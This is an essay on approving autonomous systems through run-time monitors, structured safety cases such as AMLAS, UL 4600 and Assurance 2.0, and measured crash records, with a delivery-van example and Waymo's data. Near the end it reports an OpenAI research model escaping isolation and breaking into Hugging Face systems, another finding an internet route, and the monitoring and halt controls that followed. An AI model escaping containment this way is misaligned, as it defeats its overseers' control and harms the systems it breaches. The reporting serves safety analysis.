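Learned controllers are flying real fighters. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reported in August that the X-62 had used infrared sensor data to guide itself into position against a live T-38 jet. In July, *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) described tests of other AI-capable F-16s with a "human on the loop", a person who supervises and can intervene.

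Researchers have also applied Simplex to learned components more generally. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) gives implementation details for two systems that use deep learning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes Simplex the run-time layer of a broader research programme, on the grounds that complete verification of realistic learned systems is still infeasible. Neither provides a service record comparable to that of Auto GCAS.

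### When the monitor sees a clear road

In the braking example, the monitor's input showed the lorry. Suppose instead that a pedestrian in a dark coat is standing 40 m ahead and the car's vision software misses her. The monitor calculates that the car needs 30 m to stop, receives a report of 200 m of clear road, and lets the controller drive on. The car hits her at 15 m/s. Formal verification of the monitor would not have prevented the collision, because the monitor did what its engineers had proved it would do.

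Late detection is also dangerous. If the software first detects the pedestrian at 20 m, the car covers 7.5 m before the brakes respond. Braking over the remaining 12.5 m slows it only to 10 m/s (36 km/h) by the time it hits her.

Auto GCAS avoids this problem because it has a map of the ground and mainly needs to know the aircraft's own position and motion. Pedestrians can't be mapped in advance, so a road vehicle's monitor has to detect them with sensors and may need the neural network that Bloomfield and Rushby foresaw. The regulator would then have to assess the kind of component that the monitor was supposed to make harmless. Hobbs and colleagues describe the general worry as "who checks the checker?" Conventional verification can check the switching logic, but there is no equally good way to check the perception.

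The backup also needs a safe state to aim for. A car can stop and a small helicopter can land, but an aeroplane has to keep moving, so its designers may have it fly in a level circle. Stopping a car can be dangerous in some places, such as on a level crossing, and pulling over can also cause harm. In the 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco, the car dragged a pedestrian as it pulled over.

Manoeuvres that avoid different hazards can also conflict. A drone may need to climb to clear a hill, but climbing could take it into forbidden airspace. Hobbs and colleagues describe one system that deals with the most critical hazard first and may cross the other boundary as a result. A system that considers both hazards together can find a better manoeuvre, but it costs far more and takes longer to develop.

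Finally, engineers must be able to express the hazard as a boundary on something measurable, such as height above the ground or the gap to a cyclist. A monitor can enforce a minimum distance this way, but it cannot enforce competent driving. A van that hesitates at every junction until other drivers take risks to get past it may never cross any boundary that its engineers wrote down. Similarly, a drone can report the wrong lorry to its operators while flying at a safe altitude.

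### Independent sensors and cautious limits

To address concerns about sensing, supporters of the method sensibly propose giving the monitor different sensors from the main controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that duplicating a learned component offers limited protection because the copies tend to share faults, whereas different algorithms or kinds of sensor share fewer.

How much this helps depends on which faults remain shared. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. But if a shared cause, perhaps a parked van hiding most of the person, makes both miss in one encounter in 10,000, they miss together about a hundred times as often. Developers need a lot of data to measure such rare shared failures.

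A second sensor also adds false alarms. If each sensor reports a nonexistent obstacle once every 1,000 km, and the car brakes whenever either does, it will brake unnecessarily about every 500 km and may be hit from behind each time.

The other reply is to set cautious limits. Engineers could assume a wet road and braking of only 3 m/s². The car at 15 m/s would then need 45 m to stop, and would only have to slow to 12 m/s to stop within 30 m. Assuming the worst about people would reduce its speed much more. To stop for someone who might step off the kerb 5 m ahead, even on a dry road, the car could travel at no more than 5 m/s (18 km/h). If the limits assumed that anyone on the pavement might do this, the car would have to drive that slowly along every shopping street.

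The acceptable balance between missed hazards and needless interventions varies by machine. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, where frequent needless reopening is acceptable because people can take the stairs. The balance is harder to strike for driverless vehicles, because both a missed pedestrian and a needless emergency stop can injure someone. *Synergistic Simplex* tries to ease this conflict by letting the learned and safety-checked perception systems cooperate. But the more the two systems depend on each other, the harder it is to argue that the safety-checked one would work alone.

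Run-time assurance therefore seems sound as the main basis for approval when the hazard is terrain, an airspace boundary or excessive load on a wing. For a van among pedestrians, it is better seen as one layer of protection. The van's developer would still have to justify the sensors, the safe state and the limits for the streets where it will drive.

Gross (2016), in *Verification and Validation of Complex and Autonomous Systems*, a presentation from the Air Force Research Laboratory, lists run-time assurance, proof, simulation and flight testing as evidence for an assurance case. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for Dstl, provide a template for the part of an assurance case that covers the monitor. The template has separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour, and a list of defeaters, which are recorded reasons to doubt that the guards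 will work.

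## Approval through a structured safety argument

Proofs, monitors, simulations and road tests each cover part of what an autonomous system might do. In an assurance case, the developer explains why this evidence is enough when combined. Supporters of the method accept that no list of tests will be complete. They want the developer to write out every step between the evidence and a conclusion such as "this van is safe on these streets", so that a regulator can find the weakest step and challenge it.

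Older standards also depend on an argument, but mostly leave it unstated. DO-178C lists objectives without explaining why software that meets them should be safe enough to fly. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) point out in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* that these objectives roughly correspond to claims in an assurance case. Decades of safe flying make up for the missing explanation, but the developer of a driverless van has no such record and must explain why the van should be safe enough.

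### From oil platforms to software

The method comes from British regulation of dangerous industries. After a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, nuclear operators had to justify the safety of their plants to a licensing body, and from 1984 large chemical sites had to submit safety reports. The Piper Alpha accident did most to spread the idea. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the North Sea oil and gas platform and killed 167 people.

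That day, maintenance workers had removed a safety valve from a pump and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift did not know this and started the pump when the other one failed. Gas liquids leaked out and exploded. The platform's permit system should have warned the night shift. A government inspector had visited the month before and found little wrong. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, considered that inspection superficial.

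Cullen's 1990 report recommended that the operator of every offshore installation submit a safety case to the regulator. The operator would have to show that it had identified the major hazards and controlled the risks, that its management system was adequate, and that people on board would have a refuge and a way off in an emergency. Regulations made in 1992 made safety cases a legal requirement. Cullen also wanted regulations to set goals where possible, because an operator knows its own platform better than anyone who writes general rules.

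The same is true of a company that builds a driverless van, although its task is harder. The company has to argue that the van will be safe on streets full of people whom the company does not control, whereas an oil platform stays in one place and its operator can inspect every pipe.

Early safety cases were mostly long reports in which readers struggled to find the argument. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to show the argument as a diagram, and the London consultancy Adelard developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control among the fields whose standards or regulations now require safety cases. The new UN rules on automated driving also require them.

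### The parts of a case

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the van stops for pedestrians". Evidence includes test results, proofs and inspection records. The argument explains why the evidence, or smaller claims, support a larger claim. The context specifies what the claim refers to, including which software version and which streets. An assumption is a statement the developer accepts as true without supporting it in the case. If the context or an assumption is wrong, the claim may be false even if every test result is correct.

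Both notations draw the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

| Part | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Goal", a rectangle | "Claim", an oval |
| Reasoning | "Strategy", a parallelogram | "Argument", a rounded box |
| Evidence | "Solution", a circle | "Evidence", a rectangle |
| Context | A separate rounded box | Usually part of the claim's wording |
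| Assumption | An oval marked A | A claim with nothing beneath it |

CAE now also limits the kinds of step a developer may take. Bloomfield and colleagues describe five, drawn from a study of real safety cases. A developer can split a claim into parts, make a vague claim precise, replace a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing, calculate a value, or attach evidence. Each step needs a side claim that states why the step is justified.

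Which notation developers use probably matters less than whether they write the side claims at all. Bloomfield and colleagues often omit side claims from their own outlines for brevity, but stress that a real case would need them.

### A case for the delivery van

Suppose a developer applies to run the parcel van in Edinburgh. The figures in this example are invented. The upper part of the case looks like this.

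| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The van is acceptably safe when it delivers parcels within its operational design domain |
| Context | Streets with a limit of up to 50 km/h, in daylight, without snow; software version 4 |
| Context | "Acceptably safe" means that it injures people no more often per kilometre than careful, competent delivery drivers on the same streets |
| Assumption | Depot staff clean every camera each morning |
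| Argument | Split the top claim by hazard |
| Sub-claim 1 | The van does not hit pedestrians or cyclists whom a careful, competent driver would avoid |
| Sub-claim 2 | It does not hit other vehicles that such a driver would avoid |
| Sub-claim 3 | It rarely brakes hard without reason, so drivers behind seldom run into it |
| Sub-claim 4 | It does not stop in dangerous places, such as level crossings |
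| Sub-claim 5 | It notices when it is about to leave its operational design domain, and stops safely |
| Side claim | These hazards cover all the serious ways in which the van could injure someone |

The side claim is the hardest statement in the table to support. The developer can offer its hazard analysis, the analysts' qualifications, and a comparison with crash reports from other driverless fleets. None of this proves that the list is complete, but a reviewer who thinks of a sixth hazard, such as a child climbing onto the back of the van, knows which statement it contradicts.

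To support the claim about pedestrians, the developer follows the path from the camera to the brakes. The perception software must detect the pedestrian in time, the planner must decide to give way, and the brakes must stop the van. At 50 km/h on a wet road, the van needs 39 m to stop, assuming the same brake delay and cautious braking figure as in the earlier examples. The perception sub-claim is therefore that the van detects visible pedestrians in or near its path at 40 m, and misses fewer than one in 10,000, in all light and weather its operational design domain allows.

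The developer offers three pieces of evidence:

- The software detected every pedestrian in 30,000 recorded encounters from Edinburgh's streets, none of which the training team had seen.
- A second team labelled a sample of the recordings again and found no missing pedestrians.
- On a test track, the van detected adult and child dummies at 40 m in heavy artificial rain.

A test of 30,000 encounters without a miss gives the developer 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below one in 10,000, provided the encounters are independent and resemble those the van will meet. The case must state the second condition as a side claim that the recordings represent the conditions in which the van will drive.

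A reviewer finds that the developer made all the recordings between April and September. In December, the van will often drive towards a low sun over a wet road. Bloomfield and colleagues call this kind of doubt an undercutting defeater, because it removes a reason for thinking that the van detects pedestrians without giving a reason to think that it misses them. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false.

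The developer collects 2,000 encounters with low sun and a wet road, and the software misses 12 pedestrians. That is 60 times the claimed rate, so the developer has a rebutting defeater. A yearly average might have hidden this high miss rate, because if one encounter in 100 happens in such light, these misses add only 0.6 per 10,000 to the overall rate.

The developer decides to narrow the operational design domain rather than retrain the software, which would create a new version to test. The van may no longer drive on a wet road when the sun is shining from less than 15 degrees above the horizon. This is a severe restriction in Edinburgh, where the sun stays below that height all day from mid-November to late January. The safety case also needs new evidence that the van can recognise a wet road. If a shower ends and a low sun comes out during a delivery round, the van must find somewhere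 safe to stop within minutes.

### AMLAS and the learned component

The perception software in this example needs its own, more detailed safety case. Paterson and colleagues set out AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building one. Each of its six stages comes with an argument pattern, a partly blank GSN diagram that the developer fills in. They illustrate the method with a component that detects stop signs.

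1. **Scope.** The developer describes the vehicle, its surroundings and the component's role, then sets safety requirements that do not depend on any particular technology. The component must detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of video frames when the sign is within 80 m. It must report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and place real ones within 1.2 m of their true position.
2. **Requirements for the model.** The developer translates these into measures that suit machine learning. The model must score at least 0.90 on mean average precision, a standard measure that combines missed, false and misplaced detections. It must keep that score across set levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Experts or simulations check that the translation preserves the original meaning.
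3. **Data.** The developer shows that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The example uses images from Germany for a vehicle that will drive in Britain, so someone must remove the signs that don't apply. It also has too few images of heavy rain, and the developer adds synthetic ones.
4. **Learning.** The developer records each design decision and the reason for it, trains several candidate models, and chooses the one with the best balance between missed and false signs.
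5. **Verification.** People independent of the development team test the model on deliberately difficult data that the developers have not used. They might increase simulated fog until the model falls below 0.90, then check whether the vehicle will ever meet fog that thick.
6. **Deployment.** The developer repeats the tests on the vehicle's own computer, records what the case assumes about the hardware and surroundings, and monitors whether those assumptions continue to hold.

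Much of this resembles EASA's learning assurance. It mainly adds that developers must tie each activity to a claim, which makes it easier to see which claim a result supports.

An unsafe detector could also meet the requirement in this example. Suppose there are 20 stop signs, and the detector finds 19 of them in every frame where they appear but never finds the twentieth. If each sign appears in the same number of frames, the detector is right in 95 per cent of the frames. It would pass if testers pooled the frames from all the signs, but the vehicle would still drive through one stop sign in 20. The developer therefore has to apply the requirement to each sign separately.

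Complete coverage also requires a lot of data. The levels of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage in the example give up to 1,728 combinations, so a hundred images of each would mean about 170,000 images of stop signs.

Other teams have applied AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians, a wildfire alert system and a program that recommends treatment for sepsis. Their work shows that developers can follow the method, but not that it makes components safer. Paterson and colleagues leave open how to define precise safety measures for machine learning and how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds. They designed AMLAS mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, not for large language models.

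### UL 4600 and the whole vehicle

Since AMLAS covers one component at a time, developers must combine it with guidance for the complete system. The best-known standard for driverless vehicles is UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as an example of a trend towards standards that state the required outcome and leave the method to the developer.

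UL 4600 requires a safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision. It sets no minimum test mileage or maximum crash rate. The developer must state how much risk is acceptable and defend that choice. Much of the standard consists of prompts (topics the case must address) and examples of common mistakes. The prompts extend well beyond driving, to maintenance, software tools, data links and changes over the vehicle's life. They should help with the problem of the missing sixth hazard, because each developer can draw on what others have already thought of.

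The developer must also attach measurable indicators to its claims and track them in service. One indicator for the van might be how often it detects a visible pedestrian only when they are less than 40 m away. If this happens more than once in 10,000 encounters, the perception claim is false, even if the van has not yet hit anyone.

UL 4600 requires an assessment by someone independent of the design team. But two vehicles that conform to the standard may not be equally safe, because their developers can choose different levels of acceptable risk. A regulator who wants a common minimum level of safety has to set it separately.

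### Assurance 2.0

A well-organised safety case can still be wrong. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has warned that developers arguing that a system is safe will look for evidence that supports them, and the official review of the fatal 2006 crash of a Nimrod aircraft found that its safety case had missed the danger. In response, Bloomfield and Rushby propose a stricter version of the method, Assurance 2.0. They want the justification for a decision to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. They argue that no single measure can show this, so reviewers should assess soundness, probability and doubts separately.

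Reviewers judge soundness as they would judge a logical proof, with a yes-or-no answer to whether the sub-claims, if true, guarantee the claim above them. In the van's case, the sub-claims that the software detects the pedestrian, the planner gives way and the brakes work don't guarantee that the van will stop, because the detection might reach the planner two seconds late. The step is therefore unsound, and the developer has to add a claim about the delay between the parts.

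Reviewers judge the evidence at the bottom of the tree by how strongly it favours the claim over the alternatives, because logic can't settle whether it is good enough. If a van misses no one in 30,000 summer encounters, that is strong evidence against a general miss rate of one in 1,000, since a van with that rate would almost certainly have missed someone. But it is no evidence against a fault that appears only in low winter sun, because a van with that fault would have been just as likely to get the same result.

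Bloomfield and Rushby allow reviewers to combine probabilities only once the argument is sound. If the developer has 95 per cent confidence in each of the van's five hazard claims, the doubts could add up to 25 per cent, which leaves 75 per cent confidence in all five. They use such figures mainly to assess remaining doubts and for less critical systems, where a developer may accept less confidence in return for less work. Other engineers question whether the numbers mean much.

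Developers must also search for defeaters as they build the case and record how they dealt with each. Some doubts will remain. For example, engineers may design a system to survive two faults and have good reason to expect no more, but a third is still possible. They estimate how likely a third fault is and how bad it would be, and someone decides whether to accept the residual risk. The evaluators finish with a "sentencing statement", which sets out how they understand the system, what they think of the case and whether to deploy the system.

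Bloomfield and Rushby keep the argument short enough to review by moving specialist knowledge out of it. They borrow an example from a tutorial by Holloway, in which a father wants an assurance case before his teenage son accepts a lift from a friend, Tim. Tim's licence and accident record go in the argument, and the research on how safely young men drive in a separate document that experts can review and others can reuse in their own cases.

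This extra rigour is most useful in the upper part of a safety case, where a missing step is easy to overlook in a long report. It helps less with a learned component, because even a perfectly logical argument depends on a claim such as "the software detects pedestrians", and the evidence for that claim is mostly statistical.

### Defeater Cards

Even when developers look for defeaters, they often record them badly. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that practice was inconsistent and poorly documented. Some published defeaters were so general that they amounted to "Unless it doesn't work." The team drew up 16 criteria for a good record and turned them into a standard form.

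Each card records the challenged claim, the doubt about it, why the doubt matters, who raised it, when and where it arises, and how the developer has responded. It also has fields for the assumptions behind the doubt, the limits of the remedy, the residual risk and the current status. This record would help an engineer who takes over the van's safety case three years later understand why the van may not drive in December sunshine.

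One example is a drone that flies beyond its operator's sight and combines radio signals, radar and cameras to avoid other aircraft. The safety case was based on the assumption that several sensors would be more reliable than one. But when the sensors were badly calibrated, combining them made shared errors worse, and the drone switched between "avoid" and "ignore". This happened in 15 of 100 test missions. The remedy was to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun.

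The example shows that the form helps expose gaps in an argument, but a completed form still has to be read critically. A reader can see from the card that the remedy isn't available on every drone and that the defeater remains open. The card also lists radar clutter as a possible cause, which a restriction on the camera would not fix. But it records delays of more than 1.5 seconds as a breach of a two-second limit, without explaining how.

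Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two systems and have not yet studied how other engineers use them. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer fills the case with minor, easily answered doubts and leaves out the serious ones. The cards make this easier to detect only if the reviewer knows enough to notice what is missing.

### When there is no operating domain

Some developers of general-purpose AI models have also started to work towards safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability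 brings complex behaviour that nobody designed.

The van's case depends on its operational design domain at almost every step. The developer could list hazards because it knew where the van would drive and what it would do there. A general-purpose model, by contrast, might be used both to help with homework and to run a company's software. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) divide the assurance of critical systems into eight steps. The first five, from describing the environment to checking that the safety requirements deal with every hazard, depend on knowing how people will use the system. They conclude that companies building applications on a model must carry out these steps, because its original developer can't.

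According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They trace all the system failures that did cause crashes to the requirements, or to the hazard analysis and other work behind them. A developer could therefore test a model very thoroughly and still neglect the requirements and hazard analysis.

The van's 30,000 encounters supported a miss rate because they came from the streets where it would drive. A sample of 30,000 prompts does not support such a rate for a model, because its users will do different things next month and some will deliberately look for prompts that make it misbehave.

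*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes other difficulties. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training. Evaluators often have no correct answer to compare its output with. When a company builds a product on someone else's model, the supplier may change the model without notice, and the safety case then no longer describes the system in use.

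Their templates offer several alternatives to claiming that a system is safe within its domain. A developer can claim that the system lacks a dangerous ability, that a safeguard keeps it within a limit, or that it adds no more risk than an existing system. Comparison with an existing system is useful where nobody knows the right answer, but the existing system may itself perform badly. If human officials often choose the wrong contractor, a program that does no worse may still choose badly.

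A claim that a model lacks an ability has a different weakness. Suppose skilled testers spend a month trying to make a model break into a bank's network, and fail. One defeater is that somebody with better tools or a cleverer prompt might succeed. The developer can weaken this doubt by giving the testers more time and help, but can't remove it. The claim must also be retested whenever users gain new ways to extend the model.

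Lee and colleagues illustrate their approach with a system that helps a government evaluate tenders. A safety case for this system is easier to make than one for a bare model, because the system has one job, known users and documents of a familiar kind. These limits effectively give it an operating domain, which a bare model lacks.

OpenAI similarly divides a model's life into stages. In November 2026, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the review covers the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold release if the evidence falls short. During research, the model works in an isolated environment without internet access. The developer can therefore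 make the fairly precise claim that the model can't get out, and test it by attacking the barriers.

One version of that claim has already failed. In July, an OpenAI research model escaped its isolation during a security evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain a highly capable model, and extended its monitoring. On 20 September, the monitoring system detected another model that had found a limited route to the internet. The system raised the alarm within 15 minutes, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then added two independent layers of blocking, and it now has a central control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

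Each failure showed which part of the safety argument needed to change, as the low sun did for the van. After public release, OpenAI can no longer rely on isolation, so it depends more on the model's alignment (its tendency to behave as its developers intend), along with filters, monitoring and investigation after incidents. Yet OpenAI isolates models during research because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm.

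## Approval through a measured record of performance

A regulator could also judge the van by counting how often it fails, without examining how it works. On this view, approval depends on whether the van injures fewer people per kilometre than human drivers do, not on how well its neural network is understood or how well its developer wrote the safety case. The regulator can compare the failure rate with that of people doing the same job, or with an agreed target such as aviation's one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

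This approach suits learned components because nobody has to explain what the weights do. A count of failures also covers the whole system, including faults that the hazard analysis missed. But failures that matter are rare, so a system has to run for a very long time before the count is useful evidence.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the van has a constant chance λ of injuring someone in each kilometre, and that what happens in one kilometre doesn't affect the next. Its chance of driving n kilometres without injuring anyone is (1 − λ)^n, which is very close to e^(−λn) when λ is small. Engineers want the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, so they set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for λ:

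e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record of that length would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. This is why the van's developer needed 30,000 encounters without a miss to claim a miss rate below one in 10,000. Three million kilometres without an injury support a claim of less than one injury per million kilometres. A single injury raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the developer would need 4.7 million kilometres to make the same claim.

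For aviation's target of 10^-9 failures per hour, the rule requires 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take one aircraft flying day and night about 340,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby's calculation requires only 1 billion hours, but it gives only an even chance of another billion hours without failure.

Two papers published in 1993 set out this limit. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers with one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a single failure, and testers with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. Testing can be much faster for systems that rarely have to act. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 16 days. But a flight-control computer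 receives ten or more inputs a second, so testers can't speed up its tests this way.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) conclude that if a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, an observer with no other knowledge should give it a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 999,000 is one in 1,000. Aviation's target of 10^-9 failures per hour is far stricter than such a record can support, but it is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini note that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

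Road vehicles have an easier target, because human drivers crash so often. Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to American road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016). The rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles that the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years and involve about 96 deaths.

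Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a fleet matches the human rate of reported injuries. A fleet can therefore have a convincing record on injuries long before it has one on deaths.

### Counting what the developer already knew

Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for counting the developer's earlier evidence without giving it too much weight. Ordinary Bayesian statistics starts from a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors could defend one. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, ask instead for a partial statement, such as "I am 80 per cent confident that the van meets its engineering goal". They then find the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with the statement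 could produce.

For example, a regulator might allow the van one injury per million kilometres, while its developer aimed for one per 100 million. Suppose the design evidence supports 80 per cent confidence that the van meets the developer's goal. Of 100 vans with evidence of this quality, 80 would meet the goal, and the method cautiously assumes that they only just do so. The method assumes that the other 20 are barely worse than the regulator's limit, because an unacceptable van is most likely to have a clean record if it only just exceeds that limit.

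Each van now drives a million kilometres. A van at the goal has a 99 per cent chance of injuring nobody, so about 79 of the 80 have clean records. A van at the limit has a 37 per cent chance, so about seven of the 20 do too. The regulator can therefore be about 91 per cent confident that a van with a clean record is acceptable. In symbols, with prior confidence θ, goal ε and limit p, the confidence after n clean kilometres is:

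θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

The van reaches 95 per cent after about 1.6 million clean kilometres, compared with 3 million under the simple rule. If the prior confidence were only 20 per cent, it would need about 4.4 million. The figures for road deaths follow the same pattern. Assessors who are already 90 per cent confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers need 69 million clean miles to show that it at least matches them, while those who are 10 per cent confident need 476 million.

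A single death greatly increases the number of miles the car needs to drive. The least favourable assumption about the good cars is then that they are almost perfect, because an almost perfect car would hardly ever kill anyone, which makes the death strong evidence that the car is a bad one. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, with 90 per cent prior confidence, the car needs 3.9 billion miles after one death, about 16 times as many as under a classical test.

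The reduction in test driving comes entirely from the earlier evidence. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) concludes that choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less real-world driving. The developer therefore has to explain where the 80 per cent came from, and one source is its past projects. Littlewood and Strigini show that if all of n earlier products succeeded, an observer who began with no opinion should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Three successful vans would give 80 per cent. But the new van would have to resemble them, and someone would have to know that all three met the goal of one injury per 100 million kilometres. By the 3/n rule, that would take 300 million kilometres without an injury for each van.

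A better source of confidence is probably a simple safety system that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as a run-time assurance monitor, but even then the monitor's perception may limit how much confidence is justified.

The record also needs enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that made 50,000 decisions, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A coarse log would record only the total of four errors. They found that assessors using such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

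### Waymo's record

The best test of this approach so far is the record of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
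|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 per cent |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 per cent |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 per cent |

The figures for human drivers come from police reports and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles. They leave out freeways, and Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The company counts an injury to anyone in the crash, inside or outside its car, regardless of who was at fault.

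Waymo publishes 95 per cent confidence intervals, and a reader can estimate their width from the crash counts. Its cars had about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. If the human figure is exact and chance is the only source of error, the interval for the reduction is about 79 to 85 per cent. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the counts are about three and 58, so the interval is wider, at about 85 to 99 per cent.

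These intervals don't cover errors in the benchmark. An estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to correct for this. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. Waymo makes no such correction for serious-injury or airbag crashes, so its figures probably slightly understate the reductions in those.

The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions and 93 per cent fewer with pedestrians, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes, which now make up nearly half of their injury crashes.

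The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police data also leave out untouched vehicles. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 of Waymo's more serious crash reports. In one crash, an SUV tried to drive round a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Under this rule, a similar crash on a city street would be left out unless something also hit the Waymo, even if the Waymo's behaviour had helped to cause it.

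Outside researchers have reached similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate records and judged which crashes a person would normally have reported to the police. They found 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than for human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The reduction in reportable crashes was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers, and 90 per cent fewer than for the newest human-driven cars.

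This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than the average driver in the places where they operate. But that average includes drivers who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone, and the new UN rules require performance at least as good as a competent driver's. Waymo says it can't readily calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

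Professional drivers are another possible benchmark. A report by Impact NYC found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than New York's existing for-hire fleet but a significantly higher rate of serious and fatal ones. Andrew Miller (2026), in the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects the second finding. Waymo's own count includes about three serious crashes in total, so a small change in the definition of "serious" could change the rate a great deal.

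### What the mileage shows about deaths

At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have killed about three people over Waymo's 271 million miles. So even if nobody had died in a crash with a Waymo, the record would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed to match that rate. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. The national rate is also a poor guide to city streets, because it includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles.

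Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to detect a difference in deaths, and it counts deaths in the category of serious injury or worse. Its main indirect evidence about deaths is the 95 per cent reduction in that category. Most things that prevent serious injuries, such as lower speeds and earlier braking, should also prevent deaths, so Waymo's death rate seems unlikely to be higher than that of human drivers. But the record can't rule out a rare fault that kills people without first causing a series of lesser injuries.

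The company has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the simulator, and crashes between human drivers can't include the kinds that only a driverless car would cause.

Attributing deaths becomes a problem when there are so few of them. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that, according to police, a car in Dallas struck a man in August and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. A count that ignores fault would include his death. To exclude it, someone would have to judge fault, and that person might favour the company.

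Zipper (2026) argued in January, in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, that the question was still open and that cities have better ways to prevent fatal crashes. The evidence since then makes his position hard to defend on injuries, though it is still reasonable on deaths.

### Simulated miles

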